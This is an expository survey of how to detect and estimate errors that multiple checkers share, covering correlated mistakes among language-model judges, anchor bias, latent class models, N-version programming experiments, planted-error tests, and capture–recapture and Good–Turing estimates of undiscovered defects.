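Even without knowing the right answers, one can sometimes prove that two checkers share errors. Gorbett and colleagues study pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true. They call it false agreement when both models accept the same false claim, so the false agreement rate, FA, is the fraction of false claims that both models miss.

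The formula given earlier for the joint miss rate also gives the false agreement rate, FA, and follows from the definition of correlation. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which the two checkers accept false claims, and count each error as 1 and each correct verdict as 0. The covariance of their errors is then FA − p₁p₂, which equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. FA is therefore p₁p₂, the rate that independent errors would produce, plus this covariance. Choosing checkers with less correlated errors can thus increase false agreement if they are also less accurate. Two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.1, have a false agreement rate of 5.6%, while two that each accept 10%, with a correlation of 0.3, have a rate of 3.7%.

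Even without ρ, the two error rates put limits on the overlap, known as the Fréchet bounds after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ FA ≤ min(p₁, p₂).

Two checkers cannot share more errors than the better one makes. If one accepts 70% of false claims and the other 60%, both must be wrong on at least 30% of them. If the rates are 10% and 5%, the checkers may share no errors. At these lower rates, if the errors are independent, the worse checker exposes 90% of the better one's mistakes by disagreeing. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it exposes about half, and if it makes all the same mistakes as the better one, it exposes none.

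All these calculations require knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by testing claims in pairs of which exactly one must be true, such as that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A checker that accepts both has contradicted itself, and it must have accepted a false claim, whatever the truth about the two numbers. A checker can also accept the false claim and reject the true one, which they call a flip. Whenever two checkers both accept the false claim, each has either contradicted itself or flipped:

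FA = P(both contradict themselves) + P(only the first does, and the second flips) + P(only the second does, and the first flips) + P(both flip).

Suppose two checkers judge pairs of claims, one true and one false. An observer who doesn't know which is which can count false agreement only in the pairs where both checkers accept both claims. Gorbett and colleagues call the rate of such pairs the consistency floor, because false agreement cannot be rarer than that. In their example, the checkers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The floor is therefore 6%, while the true rate of false agreement is 10%.

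Suppose that both checkers flip in the other 4 pairs, that both accept only the true claim in 80 further pairs, and that they accept no claim in common in the last 10. The observer sees 6 double contradictions and 84 pairs in which the checkers give the same consistent answer, but can't distinguish the 4 wrong answers from the 80 right ones. From what the observer sees, false agreement could be as low as 6%, if all 84 answers are right, or as high as 90%, if they are all wrong.

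Gorbett and colleagues prove that nobody can narrow this range using the verdicts alone. The proof considers each pair of claims separately. If both checkers accept both claims, they share an error whichever claim is false. If they accept exactly one claim in common, they share an error only if that claim is false. If they accept none in common, they share no error. Any of the claims accepted in common could be the false one in its pair, so both ends of the range are possible. Computing more statistics from the same verdicts cannot raise the lower end of the range unless one assumes something about which claims are true.

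Users of the checkers mostly want to know what share of the claims they agree on is false. In the example, the two checkers accept the same claim in 90 pairs, and that claim is false in 10 of them, so the actual share is 11%. The observer can certify that the share is at least 6 in 90, or about 7%, but cannot certify any maximum below 100%. Swapping the true and false claims in the 80 pairs that the checkers got right would make all 90 agreements errors without changing any verdict.

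People can rule out the swap for sixty-one and seventy-two only because they know some arithmetic. If nobody outside the group of checkers can verify a claim, nothing rules the swap out.

The consistency floor is least informative for checkers trained to answer complementary claims consistently, which are the ones people would most like to use. Such a checker rarely contradicts itself, so nearly all its errors are flips, in which it accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. The floor is then close to zero whatever the true rate is. The guarantee also requires that exactly one claim in each pair be true. If both are true, two checkers that correctly accept both will count as sharing an error.

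### When the anchor has the same flaw

Anchors can reveal shared errors that agreement between checkers cannot, but most real anchors make errors too. A common way to measure a checker's error is to subtract the anchor's score from the checker's, so any error in the anchor shifts every checker's result by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab show that random errors in the anchor are then indistinguishable from an error that all the checkers share. If the shared error has a variance of 1 and the anchor's error has a variance of 2, the estimated variance of the shared error will be 3. The anchor's errors don't change how much the checkers disagree, so that disagreement can't be used to detect them.

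A second anchor solves this problem if its errors are independent of the first anchor's and of the checkers'. An analyst can measure each checker's errors once against each anchor and calculate the covariance between the two sets of results. The anchors' errors cancel on average in this covariance. Afrin and Shihab consider this most credible when the anchors work in different ways, such as a program that verifies exact answers and a separate AI judge.

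Random errors in an anchor make the checkers look worse than they are, but an anchor that shares their flaw can make them look better. If the checkers favor long answers and the people who wrote the reference answers do too, comparing the checkers with those answers will hide part of the bias. Sunkavalli (2026), in *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation*, examines when we can measure how much of the flaw an anchor shares. In the model, each checker's score is the sum of true quality, an error common to all the checkers and an independent error. An anchor's score has the same three parts, except that the common error may be weaker or absent.

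If this model is right, two checkers and two anchors are enough, and nobody has to assume that either anchor is clean. Let K be the covariance between the two checkers' scores, P the covariance between the two anchors' scores, and M₁ and M₂ the covariances between the checkers and each anchor. Then

variance of true quality = (KP − M₁M₂) / (K + P − M₁ − M₂).

The rest follows by subtraction. For example, suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and the common error, a bias toward long answers, has a variance of 0.8. The first anchor doesn't have this bias, and the second has it at half the checkers' strength. Then K is 1.8, P is 1, M₁ is 1 and M₂ is 1.4. The formula gives 0.4/0.4 = 1, the correct variance of true quality.

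Suppose a bias toward confident wording, with a variance of 0.5, also affects both checkers and both anchors equally. All four covariances rise by 0.5, and the formula gives 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A third of what the analysis counts as quality is now bias toward confident wording. The estimates of the bias toward length are still correct, so the results look normal. Sunkavalli proves that any bias that affects checkers and anchors equally is counted as quality in this way, and that no statistic based on the variances and covariances of the scores can reveal it.

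The formula also fails if one of the two anchors shares the checkers' common error to the same degree. If the second anchor were as biased toward length as the checkers, the calculation would give 0/0, because the anchor would in effect be another checker.

Trusting one anchor without checking it can be worse. In simulations, Sunkavalli gave the second anchor errors that correlated at 0.5 with the checkers' common error. A method that assumed the first anchor was clean estimated this correlation correctly when the assumption was true. When the first anchor's errors correlated at 0.6 with the common error, the method estimated the second anchor's correlation at about zero and so reported a contaminated anchor as clean.

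These results assume that a single common error affects every checker equally, which the scores can contradict but never confirm. Sunkavalli tested two real panels, one of three people rating stories and one of six language models from different providers, and both failed a preliminary test of whether the single-error model fitted. Sunkavalli still applied the formula to the six language models, using artificial anchors with known correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. The estimates were 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03, and a correlation cannot exceed 1. Even a panel that passes the test can produce wrong estimates. If every checker receives the same badly worded instructions, for instance, they may share an extra error that no comparison within the panel can separate from the common one. The formula will then usually underestimate an anchor's contamination.

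### Assumptions that would make shared errors measurable

Statisticians can estimate error rates without knowing the right answers by making assumptions about how the errors are related. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to do this for patient records when nobody knows the patients' true condition. The algorithm starts with rough guesses about each patient's condition and uses them to estimate how often each observer is wrong. It then uses those error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

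The standard version of this method assumes conditional independence, which means that among patients who have the disease, one observer's mistake does not make another's more likely, and the same holds among patients who do not have it. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* points out that two observers are too few even under this assumption. There are five unknowns: how common the disease is, how often each observer misses it, and how often each reports it in a healthy patient. Two observers can give four possible pairs of verdicts, but the shares of patients who get each pair must add up to one, so only three of those shares are independent. A third observer raises the number of unknowns to seven, but also raises the number of possible combinations to eight, which gives seven independent shares.

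Having as many numbers as unknowns does not guarantee a solution. Allman and colleagues use a theorem by Joseph Kruskal to show that three conditionally independent observers are enough except in special cases, such as when one of them guesses at random. The data still cannot show which group of patients is the sick one. Swapping the two groups turns observers who are usually right into observers who are usually wrong, without changing any verdict. Analysts normally settle this by assuming the observers do better than chance.

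Under these assumptions, rates of agreement can reveal how accurate checkers are, even if nobody knows which claims are true. Suppose A, B and C are right about 90%, 80% and 70% of claims, whether the claims are true or false, and their errors are independent. Two checkers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so A and B agree 74% of the time, A and C 66%, and B and C 62%. A checker's margin is the share of claims it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. For each pair, the rate of agreement minus the rate of disagreement equals the product of the two checkers' margins, which is 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. A's margin is therefore √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24), or 0.8, which means A is right 90% of the time.

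Now suppose that all three checkers share a blind spot that makes them wrong on one claim in five, and that they behave as before on the rest. They agree more often, at rates of about 79%, 73% and 70%, so the same calculation gives them higher accuracies than before, even though their actual accuracies have fallen sharply.

| | Accuracy calculated from agreement | True accuracy if all are wrong on one claim in five | True accuracy if all are right on one claim in five |
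|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 91% | 72% | 92% |
| **B** | 85% | 64% | 84% |
| **C** | 78% | 56% | 76% |

The assumption that the checkers do better than chance still holds here, because even C is right more often than wrong, but the assumption of conditional independence fails. For example, if A errs on a false claim, that claim is more likely to lie in the blind spot, so B and C are more likely to err on it too.

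The three checkers' verdicts would not reveal this failure, because the calculated accuracies reproduce their pattern of agreement exactly. Checking the assumption requires more than three tests, according to *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, which compares ways of detecting a genetic variant. In the example, adding a fourth checker with the same blind spot could show that the group agrees too often for its errors to be independent, but not why. Another possible reason, shown in the last column of the table, is that one claim in five is so easy that every checker gets it right. The pattern of agreement would then be exactly the same, but the calculated accuracies would be nearly correct.

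Medical statisticians know the problem well. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that tests often work in similar ways, for instance by measuring the same substance in the blood, and that all of them may detect severe cases better than mild ones. Some statistical models allow for such links, but the analyst has to know which tests are linked, ideally from how the tests work. Conditional independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption. The p53 article found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between its laboratory methods, though it notes that a general positive correlation would make the tests look more accurate than they are. The assumption is less promising for language models, where Gorbett and colleagues found that the true rate of false agreement was often higher than the maximum they had estimated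 with the Dawid–Skene method.

Knowing the right answers to a few claims would help show whether the checkers share a blind spot, which further evidence of agreement cannot do. In the example, the three checkers are unanimous on about 61% of claims. If they share a blind spot, about a third of those unanimous verdicts are wrong, but if the extra agreement comes from easy claims, fewer than one in a hundred are. Someone who learned the truth about twenty randomly chosen unanimous claims could almost certainly tell which explanation was correct.

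## Experiments in which the right answers are known

Researchers can count shared errors directly by giving checkers problems with known answers. They did this with computer programs forty years ago, and several groups did it with AI models in 2026.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

In 1978 computer scientists proposed N-version programming, a way to protect critical systems from software faults. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority's output. The method depends on the versions failing independently, so that two of them rarely fail on the same input. Some engineers also proposed testing two versions against each other and treating any output they agreed on as correct.

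In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work. The programs read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, which differed from program to program so that a common test would not filter out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had already gone through several million tests in an earlier project.

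Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed on the same case about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255 such cases:

| Programs that failed on the same case | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
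|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 551 | 343 | 242 | 73 | 32 | 12 | 2 |

The later columns are even further from independence than the total. Three or more programs failed together on 704 of the million cases. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, the expected number would have been less than one.

About half of the 45 faults behind these failures occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer checked for only one of these angles. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, and the student with the most professional experience of such systems made several of them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone. They also suggested that testing may remove individual slips more easily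 than common misconceptions. If so, programs that have passed many tests will contain fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be common to all of them.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused these critics of misstating it. They had originally concluded only that the method might be less reliable than the assumption of independence implied, not that it was useless.

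*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI models in place of students. Each of 23 models wrote the program from the original specification in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the opening tests. At least two of these programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by models from several companies.

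Voting still helped, because it removed the errors that only one program in a group made. A single program failed on an average of 387 cases, and a majority vote among three failed on an average of 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. The remaining groups failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed because two members had made the same mistake.

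### Problems that defeat every model

Chen measured the joint miss rate of 67 language models from 21 providers. Every model attempted 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems that require a worked-out answer, and all 67 got the same 17 (5.2%) wrong. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between all pairs of language models predicted 2.3%, or seven or eight problems. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But the pattern recurred on harder mathematics problems, and on difficult programming problems, where 18 models all failed on the same 5 out of 63. Chen also drew random groups of different sizes from the 67 models. Predictions based on pairs were right for groups of two but fell further short as the groups grew, as one would expect if every model fails on a few of the same problems.

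The form of a question can hide a shared error. Chen also used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice form, 52 models all answered 130 of the questions, and at least one model was right on each. Chen then removed the answer options and put the questions to 18 models. All 18 were wrong on 10 of the 79 questions with complete results, or 12.7%. Guessing explains part of the change. If 52 models know nothing about a question and choose at random among four options, at least one will almost certainly be right. The multiple-choice test would then show no shared error, even though none of the models knew the answer.

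The 12.7% joint miss rate also depends on how Chen graded the answers. Five AI judges compared each answer with a reference answer, and a majority vote decided whether it was correct. The rate would have been 24.1% if a correct mark had required all five judges to agree, and 3.8% if it had required only one. It is above zero under every rule, but about six times as high under the strictest as under the most lenient.

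*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula given earlier for panels, the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

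All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of these items they all gave the same wrong answer, and on the other 22 they split between the two wrong answers available. Someone who treated disagreement as a warning might have caught the 22 errors, but would have had no reason to check the 29, which were among 319 items on which the judges were unanimous.

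### Whether different models make different mistakes

One remedy is to choose checkers from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested this idea on 15 openly available models from five families. They used the models' written answers and probes, which are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. With one kind of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, the correlation also fell, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

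A modest difference in checkers' accuracy can outweigh a reduction in their correlation. Under the formula for false agreement, if two checkers each accept 20% of false claims, cutting their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers their false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.2%. Among the pairs of models that Gorbett and colleagues tested, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29%.

Using probes instead of written answers reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were still at least as correlated as those in the written answers.

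Checkers that work in different ways can also make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models, which can reason before they answer, with decision models, which only assign probabilities to a fixed list of answers. On the errors that one decision model was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time.

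Some of this may be because machines and people grade by different standards. On most of the sets that used graded scales, the language models and this decision model all gave lower scores than the human raters. On one set of essays, nearly half of the average human ratings fell exactly halfway between two levels, and Rao and Callison-Burch rounded them up. A judge that chose the lower level was therefore marked wrong, though that level was just as close to the raters' average.

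*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Models judged whether research reports and records of coding work met specific requirements. The errors of three of the strongest models overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on the reports and 20.6% on the coding records. The paper concludes that failures were related more to each model's own tendencies than to the difficulty of the item.

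These overlaps are lower than the other results would suggest, but higher than independent errors would produce. Overlap usually means the number of errors that two checkers share, divided by the number that at least one of them makes. On that measure, models this accurate would overlap by roughly 4% on the reports and 7% on the coding records if their errors were independent. The actual figures are three or four times as high and correspond to a correlation of a little over 0.2, compared with 0.39 for Kohli's judges. They are also averages over pairs, so they do not determine how often all three models were wrong together.

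The remaining difference probably has two main causes. One is that the three models tended to make different kinds of error. On the coding records, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. A strict checker mostly errs by rejecting work that meets the requirement, and a lenient one by accepting work that does not. Each item has only one right answer, so these two kinds of error can never occur on the same item.

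The other likely cause is the choice of items. Peng and colleagues removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to verify. Two groups of people then labeled the rest separately, and the researchers settled disagreements by going back to the evidence. Kohli drew a third of the items from those the human annotators disagreed on most. If an ambiguous sentence leads most people to one reading and all the models to another, the result looks like a shared error, so an experiment with more such items will report more shared errors.

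### Measuring a shared error and subtracting it

Researchers who know some of the right answers can sometimes correct a shared error elsewhere. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 opinion survey questions as if they were people from each of 12 countries, then compared their answers with real survey results. The six models shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and about two-thirds of that shared part was the same in every country.

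Suppose all six models overestimate support for some policy by 15 percentage points in every country. Because they share the error, it does not change how much they disagree. But a comparison between France and Japan will be right, because the 15 points cancel out. In Zerhoudi's data, disagreement among the models was a better guide to errors in comparisons between countries than to errors about a single country.

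Zerhoudi then used the real answers from seven countries to estimate the constant part of the error for each question, and subtracted it from the models' estimates for the other five countries. The average error fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, while the models disagreed exactly as much as before. As a control, Zerhoudi subtracted other questions' corrections instead, which typically raised the error to 24.6 points.

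The correction worked because much of the error in countries with known answers was also present in the other countries. It could not remove errors that the models shared but that varied by country, which made up about a fifth of the total variance.

Relying only on disagreement between the models helped less. Zerhoudi counted a comparison between countries as invalid if it was clearly off by more than ten percentage points. Among comparisons with a clear verdict, 63.7% were invalid. Setting aside the fifth of all comparisons on which the models disagreed most, as if to send them to human pollsters, lowered the figure for the rest to 54.8%.

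### Planted errors

Where there is no answer key, people can make a partial one by planting errors, then count how many the checkers find. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) planted 60 misstated rules in solutions to engineering problems, all of which still reached the right answer. A solution might, for example, misstate when a formula applies and then use the formula correctly. Their automatic checks, which look for the expected numbers and recalculate the arithmetic, flagged none of the 60. Four AI judges labeled at most about a third of them as errors.

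Real errors of this kind were about as hard to catch. Engineers checked AI-written solutions step by step and marked the flawed steps in those that reached the right answer. The arithmetic check and an AI judge together found 36% of these flawed steps.

Gull and colleagues also tested their human expert reviewers by planting defects in the templates they used to generate problems. Fifteen experts each read four defective templates, and they rejected them in all 60 readings. These defects were of a different kind from those given to the AI judges, so the result does not show that people are three times as good as AI judges. The genuine templates allow a better comparison. AI judges passed 147 of the 150, and a majority of experts rejected 15 of those in the first round of human review.

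Planted errors measure how well checkers find errors of the same kind, and people can plant only errors they can imagine. In the example of reviewers A and B, the program had 75 ordinary defects and 100 rounding errors that neither reviewer could perceive. Suppose the manager plants 30 more ordinary defects. A and B together would find about 28 of them, or 93%. They would also find 70 real defects, and if the manager assumes that this is also 93% of the total, the total comes to 75. The planted defects would appear to confirm the original estimate, even though it misses all 100 rounding errors.

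If the manager had planted ten incorrect rounding rules, A and B would have found none of them, and the blind spot would have been obvious. But a manager who had learned from the same textbook would think the incorrect rule was right. That manager might even plant the correct rule as a defect, and A and B would report it as an error.

A computer could plant errors that nobody had imagined by changing correct work at random. But most random changes would resemble slips, such as a wrong sign or digit, rather than plausible misconceptions. Someone would also need to know that the work was correct before the change.

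### When the grader makes the same error

Each of these experiments needs a grader to decide which answers count as right. The grader may be a program, an answer key, a group of people or another AI model. If it makes the same error as the checkers, the experiment counts their wrong answers as correct.

Knight and Leveson acknowledged that all 28 of their programs, including the gold version, might share a fault. They thought this very unlikely, and added that it would only strengthen their conclusion. That is true because they were asking whether programs fail independently. But their experiment cannot show how often all the programs are wrong, because it would record every such case as a success.

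Errors in the answer key can hide shared errors, and they can also make correct answers look like shared errors. Suppose a group of models answers 1,000 questions. On 20 of them, all the models are wrong and the key is right. On another 80, the models and the key all give the same wrong answer. The true joint miss rate is 10%, but the measured rate is 2%. Now suppose the key is also wrong on 30 questions that all the models answered correctly. The measured rate rises to 5%, but 30 of the 50 answers counted as shared errors are correct. Checking by hand the questions where all the models contradict the key would probably expose those 30 errors in the key, but it would miss the other 80, because there the models and the key agree.

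Some of the failures in the experiment by Ron and colleagues were open to dispute. The specification left open which of two methods a program should use to compare an angle with a limit. The methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the task required rounded comparisons, so the two can give different results in borderline cases. Programs by one of Google's Gemini models failed these cases only because they used one method and the reference program used the other.

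Researchers can catch some faults in a grader before they use it. Chen kept only the programming problems for which the grader accepted a solution known to be correct. This guards against a grader that rejects good programs, which would make every model appear to fail, but not against one that accepts bad programs, which would hide shared errors.

Even with a perfect grader, the results may not carry over to other work. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find false claims among those that two models had both accepted. On the kind of data it was trained on, the detector ranked a false claim as more suspicious than a true one 82% of the time. On other datasets it did so about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Such a detector would be most useful on questions that nobody can answer, but researchers can train and test it only on questions that someone already can.

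An experiment can reveal more later if somebody finds a better grader. Chen's first grading program misread long answers, which made its accuracy figure for one model wrong by 26 percentage points. Chen had kept all the answers and could regrade them at no cost. Researchers who keep their checkers' verdicts can likewise regrade them when a better source of right answers appears, and count the errors that the first grader shared with the checkers.

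## Gaps and overlaps in what has been found

Researchers who don't have a full list of the defects can still use what their checkers have found to judge whether more remain. If several checkers keep finding the same few defects, the search is probably almost complete, at least for defects of that kind. If most defects have been found only once, others have probably been missed. Statisticians have made both judgments precise and worked out how much uncertainty remains.

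### A minimum for what repeated searches have missed

In 1984 the statistician Anne Chao published a formula for the smallest number of things that a set of searches is likely to have missed. It needs only f₁, the number of things found exactly once, and f₂, the number found exactly twice:

number never found ≥ f₁² / (2f₂).

If testers have found 20 defects once and 10 twice, the formula puts the number they have missed at 20 or more.

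The formula gives a minimum because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose testers find a given defect λ times on average, each time by chance. The probabilities of finding it zero times, once and twice are then e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all defects gives the expected values of f₀ (the number never found), f₁ and f₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f₁² is then at most 2f₀f₂, and the two are equal if every defect is equally easy to find. Otherwise, the number of missed defects is higher than the formula's estimate.

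λ is zero for the 100 rounding errors that reviewers A and B could not perceive. These errors add 100 to f₀ and nothing to f₁ or f₂, so the minimum is still correct but does not reflect them.

The true number can be far above the minimum. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that animal populations of very different sizes can produce almost the same pattern of captures. To adapt one of Link's later examples, suppose biologists set traps on four nights and catch 650 animals: 280 once, 180 twice, 120 three times and 70 every night. If three-quarters of the population have a 25% chance of entering a trap each night and the rest have a 75% chance, about 203 animals escaped on all four nights. If the probability instead varies smoothly from animal to animal, and many almost never enter a trap, 630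 could have escaped. Both populations would produce captures in exactly these proportions. Chao's minimum, adjusted for four nights, is 163.

Even when every animal has some chance of being caught, it can be impossible to tell from capture data how many were missed. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) describes two populations in which every animal has at least a 5% chance of capture over six attempts. For every 100 animals caught, 15 escape in one population and 22 in the other, yet the data are identical. In another pair, with five attempts, the figures are 83 and 156, and the data differ so slightly that only an enormous sample could distinguish the populations.

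Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006), in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*, replied that the number becomes identifiable once the analyst assumes a particular form for how the probability of capture varies between animals. For example, four attempts are enough if the population consists of two groups, each with its own probability of capture. Link answered that the analyst cannot tell from the data which form is right. In the example of the 650 animals, each form gives a single estimate of the whole population, but one estimate is 50% larger than the other.

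Mao (2008), in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, argued that the counts set a minimum for the number unseen but no maximum. Mao therefore considered Link too pessimistic in concluding that, without strong assumptions, the counts reveal "essentially nothing" about that number. In one real set of records, three searches found 187 individuals once, 56 twice and 28 three times. Chao's formula, adjusted for three searches, gives a minimum of 208 unseen. Mao constructed models with from 209 to 297 unseen that reproduce all three counts exactly. There is no maximum because any number of individuals who are almost impossible to find could exist with hardly any effect on the counts. Holzmann and Munk accepted this in a printed reply.

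A minimum can still be useful. Mao imagines a study that has recorded 20,000 people who inject drugs in Los Angeles. Health officials could plan better if they knew with 95% confidence that there were at least 30,000. More data would make the minimum more precise but would not reveal the true number. *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities* (Farcomeni and Tardella, 2012) shows that one kind of estimate converges on the best available minimum as the data accumulate.

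### Borrowing a correction from other records

To estimate more than a minimum, analysts have to assume something about how the searches are related. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics did this when it used two official lists to estimate how many people the police had killed in eight of the years from 2003 to 2011. Lum and Ball (2015) reexamined the estimate in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*. Both lists included 1,681 of the deaths, 1,939 were only on one list, and 1,704 were only on the other. The formula for two reviewers gives 1,939 × 1,704 / 1,681, or about 1,966 deaths missing from both. The bureau made separate estimates for subgroups and estimated that 2,103 deaths were missing, for a total of 7,427.

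Both calculations assume that the lists are independent, which Lum and Ball doubted. In 26 states, officials found deaths for one of the lists only through the news media, and a killing that attracts reporters is probably more likely to be on the other list too. Two lists are not enough to measure this dependence, so Lum and Ball used values from Colombia, Guatemala, Kosovo, Sierra Leone and Syria, which had at least three lists of killings each and where most pairs of lists tended to include the same victims.

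The correction multiplies the 1,966 by an odds ratio, which is the odds of being on one list for victims who are on the other, divided by the same odds for victims who are not. Values typical of the five countries raise the total to about 10,000, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.4. The share of deaths on neither list rises from 28% to 47%.

The direction of this correction is more convincing than its size. It is clear why official lists would miss the same people, but less clear why they would do so to the same degree in the United States as in Syria. The figures for the five countries also come from models that allow for dependence between pairs of lists but not for more complicated links among three or more. If every list in a country missed some killings for the same reason, the correction does not account for those killings.

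Newer methods still need assumptions, but weaker ones. In *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity*, Dulce Rubio and Kennedy (2024) assume a limit on how strongly some of the lists depend on each other, but only among people whom all the other lists missed. They also calculate how the estimate changes if the assumption fails by a given amount. Someone who knows how the lists were made can then judge which amounts are realistic.

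### The chance that the next find is new

It is easier to estimate how likely the next find is to be something new. The statistician I. J. Good published the usual answer in 1953, and it is known as the Good–Turing estimate:

chance that the next observation is new ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of observations so far. Suppose a help desk has received 200 crash reports, and 12 defects account for one report each. The chance that the next report reveals a new defect is then about 12/200, or 6%. To see why, shuffle the 200 reports and look at the last one. It reveals a defect that is absent from the other 199 only if it is one of the 12 single reports, which has a probability of 12/200. The next report to arrive is in almost the same position, provided that reports keep coming from the same source.

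Even a long record of defects can omit many of them. By a formula in *The Statistical Compass* (2026), a program with 100 equally common defects would still have about 37 unseen after 100 reports and about 5 after 300.

Software testers can apply the estimate to fuzzing, running a program on huge numbers of randomly altered inputs. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) treats the inputs as animals and the paths they take through the program as species. In one experiment, AFL, a popular fuzzer, ran for a week on libjpeg-turbo, which many browsers use to read images.

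| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Paths taken once | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken twice | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 1 in 142,000 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

The last row uses Chao's formula, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370 paths after 12 hours but only about 5,200 after 24. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, and the estimated total was 5,408. The 12-hour estimate was therefore probably too high, and the 24-hour estimate was certainly too low. This is probably because AFL adapts its inputs to what it has already found, whereas the formulas assume that the chance of finding each path stays fixed. In tests on six programs, Böhme found that the estimates generally improved as testing went on.

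AFL ran on the image software all week without crashing it. Böhme argues that testers can quantify what such a result means. If the testing tools would recognize a vulnerability, the chance that the next input reveals one is at most the chance that the input takes a new path. Hamlet and Taylor had argued earlier that no amount of testing without a failure gives confidence that a program is free of vulnerabilities. Both claims can be true, because a flaw that one input in a trillion triggers hardly affects Böhme's probability, but an attacker who knows about the flaw can choose that input every time.

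Böhme's figures also cover only the inputs that AFL can generate by altering its starting files. A path that none of those inputs can reach will never be among the paths taken once, so the estimate will not reflect it. The experiment's failure detector looked for memory errors, so it would not have flagged a picture in the wrong colors. With enough reviewers from A and B's school, the estimate would correctly predict that the next reviewer would find nothing new, even though the 100 rounding errors were still there.

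These estimates are hard to test on large programs because nobody knows how much of the code is reachable. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to test 12 of the formulas. The first is to generate artificial programs whose reachable code is known, so that the estimates can be compared with the true figure. The second is to group the results from 32 real programs into periods of different lengths, such as 15 minutes or an hour, and check that the estimates change little. Like Regnault's comparison of thermometers, this second check can rule out a formula but cannot show that it is right.

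*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good–Turing approach to machine-learning systems. It estimates how often a system will meet situations that are missing from its data or too rare there for it to be reliable. Engineers can use this estimate to decide when the system should decline to answer. Like the Good–Turing estimate, it is informative only if future situations come from the same source as past ones.

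### Damage that returning aircraft did not show

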